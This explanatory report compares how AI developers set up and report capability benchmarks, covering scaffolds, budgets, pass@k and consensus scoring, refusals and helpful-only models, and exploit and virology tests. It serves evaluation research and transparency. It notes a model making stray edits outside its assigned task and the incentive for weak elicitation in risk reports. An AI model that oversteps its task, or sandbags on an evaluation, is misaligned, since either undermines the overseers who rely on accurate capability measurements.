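# How elicitation settings differ behind AI developers' scores on the same capability benchmark

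## What an elicitation setting is and how it enters a score

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. AI developers run new models on benchmarks and publish the scores in launch announcements and in system cards (which some developers call model reports), documents that describe a new model and its test results. Many benchmarks are public, so several developers report scores on the same ones, and customers, researchers and officials compare the scores. Some benchmarks measure useful skills such as fixing software. Others measure skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems and troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and developers use those results to judge how risky a model is.

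A benchmark seldom specifies everything about how testers should run a model on its tasks. One tester may give the model a web browser, a long time to work and several tries at each problem, while another allows a single try with no tools. Elicitation is the effort and methods that testers use to get a model's best possible performance on a test. An elicitation setting is any choice about how to run a model on a test that can change its score while the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the test's tasks stay the same.

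### One run, from task to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in enough detail to follow step by step. Its tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams exploit a weakness in a program or website to obtain a secret string of text, the flag. One task involves a website that uses one-time passwords. The site's source code reveals a username and password, and its login code wrongly accepts "true" in place of the one-time password. A solver has to find and combine both mistakes.

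The run starts with a prompt, which states the goal, the server's address and the names of the files. A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. This software is the scaffold, or harness. It runs the model as an agent, and it comprises the prompts, the tool interface, the handling of memory, the retries and the stopping rules. The Cybench scaffold repeats a loop:

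- Act: r_t, a_t = Act(m_t). The model reads the memory m_t and writes a response r_t, which contains an action a_t, a command for the computer.
- Execute: s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t). The scaffold runs the command on an isolated Linux machine, whose state changes from s_{t−1} to s_t, and collects the output o_t.
- Update: m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t). The scaffold adds the response and the output to the memory, and the next round begins.

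The model performs the first step. The tester wrote the other two, and so decides what the model reads in the next round. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches the limit on rounds. A grading program then compares the answer with the flag and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all 40 tasks, so solving one more task raises it by 2.5 percentage points, for example from 50% to 52.5%. Unless the tester adds tools, a plain question-and-answer test has no loop, only a prompt, a reply and a grader.

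### The tests that recur

Cybench draws its 40 tasks from four professional competitions. Zhang and colleagues rate each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

Two other tests of potentially dangerous capabilities come up often. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners released in 2025, has 322 questions on practical virology lab problems, many of them with images. RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, such as making a program run faster. Each run gets a graded score instead of a pass or fail, and METR had human experts spend eight hours on the same tasks for comparison.

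In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a code repository and a written report of a problem, and has to edit the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check that the edit fixes the problem and that everything else still works. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from the older SWE-bench, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. Models from three developers could also recite parts of some solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

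*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 harder problems from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. Scores can differ greatly between these parts. In the paper's own runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the start-ups' problems.

Terminal-Bench has a model complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, and each task comes with automatic tests that check the result. Its published limit is a time limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had to convert that limit into an amount of text to compare it with the limits of other tests. Most of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

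The remaining two are question sets. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has 2,500 expert-level questions from over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) has 466 questions, in three levels of difficulty, that are simple in concept but laborious to answer. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. Most require web browsing, file reading or other tools, and the tester chooses which tools to provide, so a GAIA score describes a model together with its tools.

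### Where the tester chooses

Zhang and colleagues gave each model 15 rounds per Cybench task. The model's memory held only the opening prompt and the last three rounds, so it lost earlier findings unless it had repeated them in its notes. They also capped each response at 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but raised the cap to 32,768 for OpenAI's o1-preview because it often returned an empty response under the lower cap. If they had kept the same cap for every model, they would have recorded failures that had little to do with hacking.

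A token budget is the total number of tokens a model may read and write on one task before the run stops, unlike a cap on the length of a single response. Some testers limit time or turns instead. Deng and colleagues, for example, allowed 50 turns. McFadyen and colleagues put the usual published budget for Humanity's Last Exam at 64,000 tokens per question and allowed 5 million in their own runs. A budget that large helps only if the scaffold can handle runs longer than the model can read at once, so their scaffold had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. If a tester raises the budget without such a step, scores may stop rising because of the software.

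Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much reasoning a model does before each step. McFadyen and colleagues ran all models in their main experiment at high effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per step. Effort, budget and number of attempts together determine most of the inference compute, which is the computing used while the model works on a task rather than during training.

Testers also decide how much feedback a model gets on its answers. In one condition of the same study, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct and could try again, up to 999 times within one run. Both conditions produce a percentage on the same test, but a high score is much easier to get in the second.

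Giving a model more tools does not always raise its score. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of their scaffold on two models, counting the best of three attempts. With the standard version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied at 17.5%. With a version that gave them a fuller terminal, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. Claude gained only one task and GPT-4o lost three, so chance may explain much of the changes, and newer models have long since replaced both. Still, the example shows how using the same setting for two models can favour one of them.

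Prompt wording and temperature (which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token) matter too, though perhaps less than they once did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Each library had its own prompt, and the four used three different default temperatures. When Epoch AI varied both with one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than they varied between runs with the same settings. On tests with an agent loop, Epoch AI expects prompts to matter more and finds that the scaffold matters most.

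On dangerous-capability tests, a model may refuse to attempt a task. Early prompts for Cybench drew refusals, so Zhang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system's vulnerabilities. After that, only two of the eight models refused at all. A developer can avoid refusals more thoroughly by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its weights differ slightly from those of the public version, but the choice between the two still counts as an elicitation setting because its purpose, like that of the other settings, is to find out what the model can do.

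Some settings are easy to overlook, such as which model grades the answers and how the tested model is accessed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a second model judges whether an answer matches the official one. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, while McFadyen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI found that the same open model scored differently depending on which company hosted it, partly because some hosts cut answers short. Epoch AI also cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that scores on one agent test differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the industry's standard one.

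A separate problem is that testers sometimes change the test itself but keep its name. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and used a sample of the rest, and they warn against comparing their absolute scores with published ones.

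All of these settings affect the single percentage that is reported. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that unless budgets are disclosed and matched, nobody can tell whether a gain came from a better method or more spending. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, says that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

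### Several attempts, one score

Several scores with similar names treat the number of attempts differently. In the simplest case, the model tries each task once. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% and GPT-4o scored 12.5% with a single attempt per task. When the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4o rose to 17.5% and Claude's score did not change.

The chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k. Testers could estimate it by making k attempts and looking for a success, but the result would vary a lot from one try to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, make a larger number of trials n, count the successes c, and calculate

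pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only failures. What remains is the share with at least one success, and the average over all tasks gives the benchmark score.

Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 30 trials. Its pass@1 is 1 − 27/30, or 10%. For 12 attempts, the fraction C(27, 12)/C(30, 12) reduces to (18 × 17 × 16)/(30 × 29 × 28), about 0.20, so pass@12 is about 80%. For 30 attempts, it is 100%, since the only possible group of 30 trials contains all three successes. This last estimate is not very reliable, because a single success in the 30 trials would also have produced it.

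Chen and colleagues show that estimates computed directly from the success rate are too low on average. Here, a success rate of 10% would give 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. This calculation treats the 12 attempts as draws with replacement, so it can count the same failed trial twice.

A reader also cannot work out a benchmark's pass@12 from its pass@1. If a model always solves the same four tasks on a 40-task test and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@12 are both 10%. If it solves every task in 3 of 30 trials, its pass@1 is still 10%, but its pass@12 is about 80%. Running tasks repeatedly does not by itself make a score pass@k. A developer that runs each task ten times and averages the results is still reporting pass@1, with less noise.

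In practice, some method has to pick which of the k attempts to submit, and the resulting score is called best-of-k. It equals pass@k if the method always picks a correct attempt when there is one, and is lower otherwise. Chen and colleagues measured the gap on 164 short programming problems with an early code-writing model. One attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts, picking the one in which the model had the highest average confidence solved 44.5%, and picking with the help of the grading tests solved 77.5%. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

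Consensus@k is the score when the tester submits the most common answer among k attempts. It helps when wrong answers scatter and the right one keeps coming back. It hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake. Imagine a question on which a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | consensus@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
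| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15% |

More attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer wins the vote, so consensus@k falls below pass@1 while pass@k climbs towards 100%.

Which of these scores makes sense depends on the task. Pass@k is meaningful for hacking, because an attacker who tries twelve times can see which attempt worked. It means very little on a multiple-choice question with five options, where random guessing would reach a pass@12 of 93%.

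### Comparing models and finding a ceiling

People run benchmarks for two purposes. A buyer or researcher may want to know which of two models is better, while somebody assessing risk wants to know the most a model can do.

To compare models, the tester holds the settings fixed. Deng and colleagues used the same scaffold, prompt and turn limit for every model. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for this, and warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test and makes direct comparison difficult. The SWE-bench website has a full leaderboard that accepts any system, including those that make several attempts and review them, and a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard that compares language models directly.

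Using the same settings for every model can still favour some models over others, as happened with the fuller terminal in Cybench and the response cap that stopped o1-preview from answering. Deng and colleagues tried a second popular scaffold but dropped it because it handled edits across several files poorly, and most of their problems require such edits. A ranking from a standardised run therefore applies to that set-up and might differ under another.

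To find a ceiling, a tester instead chooses the settings that suit the model best, with generous budgets, several attempts, good tools and no refusals. People outside the developer can also improve a scaffold after the model's release. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. It concluded that risk assessments have to consider such outside improvements.

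A model that succeeds in a ceiling run without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or may have run out of tokens, lost track of its notes or declined to try. McFadyen and colleagues add that if scores are still climbing at the largest budget in a test, the test has captured only part of what the model can achieve. *CT0* describes developers' high-effort scores as legitimate upper bounds for judging risk, which seems too strong because a better scaffold may soon produce higher scores. The paper is right, though, that a score from the best of several long attempts should not be plotted on the same axis as a score from one attempt on a fixed budget.

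Developers sometimes use the same test to promote a model and to assess its risks. OpenAI, for example, has used SWE-bench Verified as a standard figure in model launches and as one measure of whether a model's autonomy poses a risk. In a launch, a high score helps to sell the model. In a risk report, a low score on a dangerous capability supports the case that the model needs no costly extra safeguards, and weak elicitation can produce a low score. A developer therefore has a reason to put more effort into elicitation for the launch than for the risk report, though this doesn't show whether any developer has done so. Developers also have reasons to elicit strongly for risk reports. One that reports a low score could be embarrassed if outsiders elicit much more capability after release, and one that sells security tools may want a high score for hacking.

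## What developers' reports say about their settings

Developers disclose settings in launch announcements, system cards, methodology pages and separate reports on severe risks, and a reader may need several of these to reconstruct a single run. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared the tests of eight companies in late 2025. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites both a model card and a technical report for the cybersecurity tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some results appear in separate documents, such as Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers only severe risks. Developers also revise these documents. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed it six days later, partly to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model.

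### One system card in detail

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, illustrates how much a developer may disclose and what it may leave out. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users get Mythos, which blocks fewer. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for the November versions in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

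Anthropic reports default settings and notes exceptions. By default, the model ran at maximum effort and standard temperature, with adaptive thinking, which lets the amount of reasoning vary with the task. It could read at most a million tokens at once, and each score is an average over five trials. Anthropic prints these defaults under its table of general capabilities and does not make clear whether they also cover the biology and cybersecurity tests. Some entries use more or fewer trials, such as 16 per problem on a physics test and four on a mathematics test. All of these are still pass@1 scores because Anthropic averages the trials.

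The entry for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, is one of the most detailed. Anthropic reports using its own coding agent, Claude Code, as the scaffold, in a mode called "bare" and at maximum effort. It ran 10 trials per task for Mythos 5.1 and 15 for Fable 5.1 and two older models, and it gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. According to Anthropic, scores on earlier versions of the test depended heavily on time limits and on the resources of the test machines. Version 4.0 allows more time and, on a few tasks, more memory and processing power, though the choice of provider for the isolated machines may still affect some results. The entry doesn't give the time limits.

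On FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition, Anthropic departed from its default. It reported 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort and 64.9% for the older Fable 5 at the second-highest level. Fable 5.1's score peaks at medium because at higher effort it makes more small edits outside the assigned task, and any such edit counts as a failure. Anthropic therefore chose a different effort level to suit each model, which makes sense for finding each model's best score but means the two scores were not produced at the same effort. Anthropic also found that an instruction to be brief reduced the stray edits. It left that instruction out of the reported runs to follow the official version of the test, so the published score may be somewhat lower than the model's best.

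The cybersecurity chapter reports settings less consistently. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks, and can capture up to 16 "flags" for its progress on each. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in the benchmark's own scaffold, with a limit of 300 turns and five trials per flaw. It ran the whole set under two conditions. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying whenever it gave up early. The entry does not give the reasoning effort.

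Anthropic reports results on ExploitGym, which has 869 real vulnerabilities, with time limits of two hours and six hours, but does not state the scaffold, effort level or number of attempts. It does disclose that, unusually, the tested model itself judges whether its attack used the intended flaw.

Developers disclose the least about their settings for biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic describes the score as a mean over all trials but does not give the number of trials, and it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the test. It also says it updated its implementation of VCT to support thinking and effort settings, but does not name the levels it used. It is unclear which version of the model produced the score, because Anthropic attributes all the risk tests to the final version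 in one passage, but in the biology chapter attributes several scores to an earlier helpful-only version without identifying which ones.

### Settings by developer

The table below compares these entries with what other sources record about the same kinds of test. The OpenAI entry for Terminal-Bench comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, which Anthropic quotes. The 2025 entries come from the Future of Life Institute and from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The entry for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, is based on *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter in its system card.

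"Not stated" means the developer's description of the test gives no value. A dash marks an empty cell and does not imply that the developer withheld anything. Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 entries, so these entries do not show what the same companies disclose today.

| Test | Developer and model | Scaffold | Tools | Token or time limit | Attempts and aggregation | Reasoning effort |
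|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (Sept. 2026) | Claude Code, "bare" mode | Command line | Not stated | Mean of 15 trials per task | Maximum |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (leaderboard, 2026) | Codex CLI | Command line | – | – | Maximum |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Sept. 2026) | Benchmark authors' scaffold | Not stated | 300 turns | Mean of 5 trials per flaw in each of two conditions | Not stated |
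| ExploitGym | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Sept. 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | 2 hours and 6 hours | Count of successes; attempts not stated | Not stated |
| Cybench | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (Apr. 2026) | – | "Think" tool | – | pass@1 on 35 of the 40 tasks | Default, thinking off |
| Cybench | xAI, Grok 4 (Aug. 2025) | Agent harness in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test software | – | – | – | – |
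| VCT | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Sept. 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mean over trials; number not stated | Not stated |
| VCT | OpenAI, o3 (Apr. 2025) | – | – | – | consensus@32 | – |
| VCT | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | – | Not stated | – | Not stated | – |

Terminal-Bench allows the closest comparison, since both models ran on the same version of the test at maximum effort. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. However, each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, as it presumably does for many customers, so the scores reflect the agents as well as the models. The table doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if both models used the same agent.

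Developers often didn't run the same tests. In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison, only Anthropic and xAI reported Cybench scores. OpenAI and Google tested hacking with other sets of capture-the-flag challenges. For AI research, Google ran five of the seven RE-Bench tasks in METR's scaffold, with minimal adjustments. It left out the other two because of security concerns about internet access. Anthropic relied largely on tasks it had built, and OpenAI used several other benchmarks along with problems from its own work. Four developers used some form of VCT, but their question sets and answer formats differed, so their scores would be hard to compare even if their settings were the same.

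Several companies disclosed far less. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help attackers plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but the Institute found no description of the tests' scope or methods. It found no mention by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba of tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a section on capabilities with both useful and harmful uses, and the Institute's summary of it mentions Cybench and a text-only version of VCT.

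Even a complete table of settings would not show how much each setting affects the score. A limit of 300 turns could have lowered the model's score by many points or not at all, depending on how often it was still making progress when the run ended. Measuring the effect requires running the same model on the same tasks with a different limit. Developers occasionally publish such comparisons. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 60.9% without them. On ExploitBench, the instruction to keep trying raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 to 12.61 flags out of 16.

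The changes to VCT are harder to interpret. When Anthropic moved to an updated version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic sees no meaningful difference in dangerous capability here, which is plausible for shifts of this size. But the card doesn't separate the effect of the new thinking and effort settings from the effects of other software changes or chance.

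Developers also choose which results to publish. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks with METR for this and other Claude models. The card's main summary of capabilities covers 13 tests, and later chapters add others. Such selection is unavoidable in a readable document, but it means the published pairs of settings are not a random sample.

### Reporting in spring 2025

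Reports from a year and a half earlier already showed large differences in how developers counted attempts. The Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had disclosed by then. On capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI reported pass@12. If a model solves a challenge in only one of 30 trials, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives a pass@1 of about 3%, a pass@12 of 40% and a pass@30 of 100%. A model that solves many challenges only rarely would therefore score much higher on Anthropic's statistic than on OpenAI's.

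The two companies also used different challenges. Anthropic's set contained 39 tasks from Cybench and 58 others, according to the July 2025 edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Converting the companies' hacking scores to the same number of attempts would therefore not have been enough to make them comparable.

In biology, OpenAI reported consensus@32 on multiple-choice questions, while Anthropic used pass@5 for some long virology tasks. These statistics can move in opposite directions as the number of attempts grows. On tests of AI research, OpenAI often reported pass@1. The Institute found no mention of tools or multiple attempts in the material from Google or Meta, and no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. It also recorded that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only versions of their models.

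Anthropic later changed how it counted successes. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it ran, measured as pass@1. Pass@30 would have added nothing to a perfect pass@1 score. By September, the cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's card included neither Cybench nor CyberGym, another test from its earlier reports. Anthropic dropped CyberGym because it had become so easy that it no longer separated new models. A developer's settings are difficult to follow over time because the test often changes too.

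Reed and colleagues looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each report with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and others developed STREAM in consultation with experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

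Three of the criteria concern elicitation directly. A report should specify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques, in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. Other criteria cover the number of runs, the uncertainty of the scores, and any results under alternative conditions. A report that met all the criteria would let a reader reconstruct much of what the tester did and sometimes see how the tester's choices affected the scores.

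For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and noted the evidence for each judgement. All three then met to resolve disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections before settling the final ratings.

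Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one of the three reports. None of the reports met the other seven even in part, including the criterion on elicitation techniques. Partial credit required every item on a criterion's minimum list, so each report left out at least one required item on elicitation, though it could still contain useful information about it. For example, a developer can disclose that it used pass@30 and a helpful-only model but omit the prompts, the token budget or the rules for stopping a run.

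Reports on individual tests were weaker than the combined total of 16 suggests. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different information. For their versions of VCT, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

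Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. But all three appeared before STREAM, so their writers could not have aimed to meet it. The ratings also depend on judgement, and one of the raters had led the work on the standard. The double rating and the companies' chance to object reduce this problem but don't remove it.

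Developers sometimes have good reasons for leaving out details. In biology, a full description of prompts and test questions could help someone cause harm, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Several companies share more with government AI institutes than with the public. Under STREAM, a report still gets credit for sensitive details it omits if an outside party has confirmed them. These reasons don't justify withholding the number of trials or the effort level, which reveal nothing dangerous.

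Model versions are also easy to disclose. In its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It also identifies the snapshot it tested by the label used in another of its reports, so readers can tell that the findings concern an early version of the model. Readers cannot tell which version Anthropic's biology scores describe, because Anthropic's attribution of them is uncertain.

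### How developers assemble launch tables

Developers usually launch a model with a table comparing its scores with those of its rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did this within a few days of each other in early September 2026, and all four reported scores on DeepSWE. This benchmark has 113 long software tasks and uses hidden tests to grade the solutions. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the four launches and traced many of the numbers to their sources.

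| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% | In general, rivals' reports and public leaderboards |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% | DataCurve's public leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% | Apparently Anthropic's card, for Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% | DataCurve's public leaderboard |

The four scores come from separate experiments, so they are not a simple ranking. According to Marie, the developers only partly disclosed their test conditions, which sometimes differed in important ways. The top three models are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks out of 113, and Fable 5.1 is about nine tasks behind the leader. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's score as an average over five trials. It says that some of the hidden tests fit only one reference solution, and that Fable 5.1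 lost points for valid solutions that checked their inputs more thoroughly than the task required. Anthropic has an obvious motive to blame the grader for a low score, but if it is right, a scaffold or prompt that discourages extra work could raise the score without making the model any better at programming.

The rivals' scores in these tables came from several sources. Marie reports that Google says on its methodology page that it generally uses other developers' own results. It used public leaderboards instead for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and took Claude Opus 5's score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from Anthropic's announcement. Meta ran its own model and chose comparison scores from its own evaluations, official leaderboards or rivals' publications. Anthropic took most of its rivals' scores from their reports or from leaderboards, and ran some of the tests itself.

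A launch table can also include results that no AI developer produced. Anthropic's card includes scores on CursorBench, which the coding company Cursor measured in its own production agent, and on FrontierSWE v2, which the company Proximal ran in its own scaffold at maximum effort. In each of these rows, one tester ran all the models, but the Terminal-Bench results further down the table come from different testers.

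OpenAI's sources are less certain, because Marie inferred them from matching numbers. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3, the same scores Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three scores on Humanity's Last Exam also match, as does Fable 5.1's 67.4 on DeepSWE. Anthropic's card gives two results for each of the older Claude models. Fable 5 scored 44.5% on the public leaderboard and 42.0% in Anthropic's own runs, while Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the leaderboard and 52.3% in Anthropic's runs. OpenAI's table has the numbers from Anthropic's runs, so they can't have come from the leaderboard.

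Marie considers it acceptable for a developer to reuse a published score if it names the source and the test conditions are the same. A developer knows its own model best. If it ran a rival's model in an unfamiliar scaffold with poorly chosen settings, the rival would probably score too low, and readers would have reason to distrust the result. Anthropic's two sets of Terminal-Bench scores suggest that copying can be harmless when the set-up matches. Both came from runs in Claude Code, and they differ by 0.5 points for Opus 5 and 2.5 points for Fable 5.

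Cost is another reason to reuse existing results. On FrontierSWE v2, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task, so a full evaluation of one such model, with 34 tasks and five trials each, could take around 3,400 hours of running time. Repeating that for every rival would be expensive, and it might add little if a competent tester has already run the evaluation.

Marie objects that developers often treat their new model and its rivals unequally. A developer may try many configurations for its own model and then use the newest scaffold and the highest effort, but copy a rival's score from an older run at lower effort. The table then seems to compare models tested under the same conditions when they were not. Marie also found that some of the launch tables listed very different scores for the same rival model on tests with the same name, which suggests that the test version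 or the settings had changed.

Differences in settings can favour a developer's competitors. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compares results on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It gives pass@1 for Google's model, while the other results, taken from the website MathArena, are the best of 32 attempts. The number of attempts favoured the competitors, although pass@1 doesn't show how much computing went into each answer. Google disclosed the difference in the notes.

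Naming the source therefore helps even when the settings differ. Readers of Google's and Meta's methodology pages can trace a rival's DeepSWE score to the leaderboard and look for its settings there. Marie had to trace the scores in OpenAI's table by comparing digits. Settings can also be left out when a score is copied. Anthropic's text notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% running in Codex CLI at maximum effort, but the summary table gives only a rounded 37%.

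Safeguards can also affect scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench with every safeguard off, and warns that its results may not be comparable with leaderboard entries for models tested as deployed. If a launch table combined the two, a rival model might appear worse at hacking only because its safeguards had blocked the attempts.

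## One model, one test, two testers

Even without a planned experiment, a model sometimes gets two scores on the same test because an outsider repeats the developer's test or the developer recounts its own results. Some of these pairs of scores are nearly identical. In the pair that differs most, one tester gave the model 0.05 out of 1 and the other gave it 1.

### Meta's exploit tests

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of its tasks require a model to find and exploit memory errors in small, artificial programs. Meta concluded that no model did very well on these tasks and that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

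Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, considered Meta's procedure unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a program's entire source code and asked for an input that would break the program. The model had to reply with only that input, without writing out any reasoning, running the program or correcting a near miss.

Glazunov and Brand first repeated this procedure and then ran the same tasks in their own scaffold, Naptime. There, the model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. In one group of tasks, the model has to overflow a buffer (an area of memory with a fixed size) so that the program prints a score it could not normally reach. The average results on this group were:

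| Set-up | Attempts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | – |
| Meta's procedure, repeated by Project Zero | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Meta's procedure, repeated by Project Zero | 20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Naptime | 1 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Naptime | 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Project Zero got almost the same low scores as Meta when it used Meta's procedure, so the later rise must come from what it changed. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 with 20 attempts under Meta's procedure, and all its successes were partial solutions worth half marks. It scored 0.71 with a single attempt in Naptime. The tools, the room for reasoning and the chance to correct mistakes therefore mattered far more than the number of attempts, though the comparison does not show how much each contributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, gained more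 from extra attempts than from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls.

Glazunov and Brand also found that an omission in the prompt lowered smaller models' scores. Meta's prompt left out that the task was to exploit a memory error, so Naptime's did too. When they added a sentence about it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

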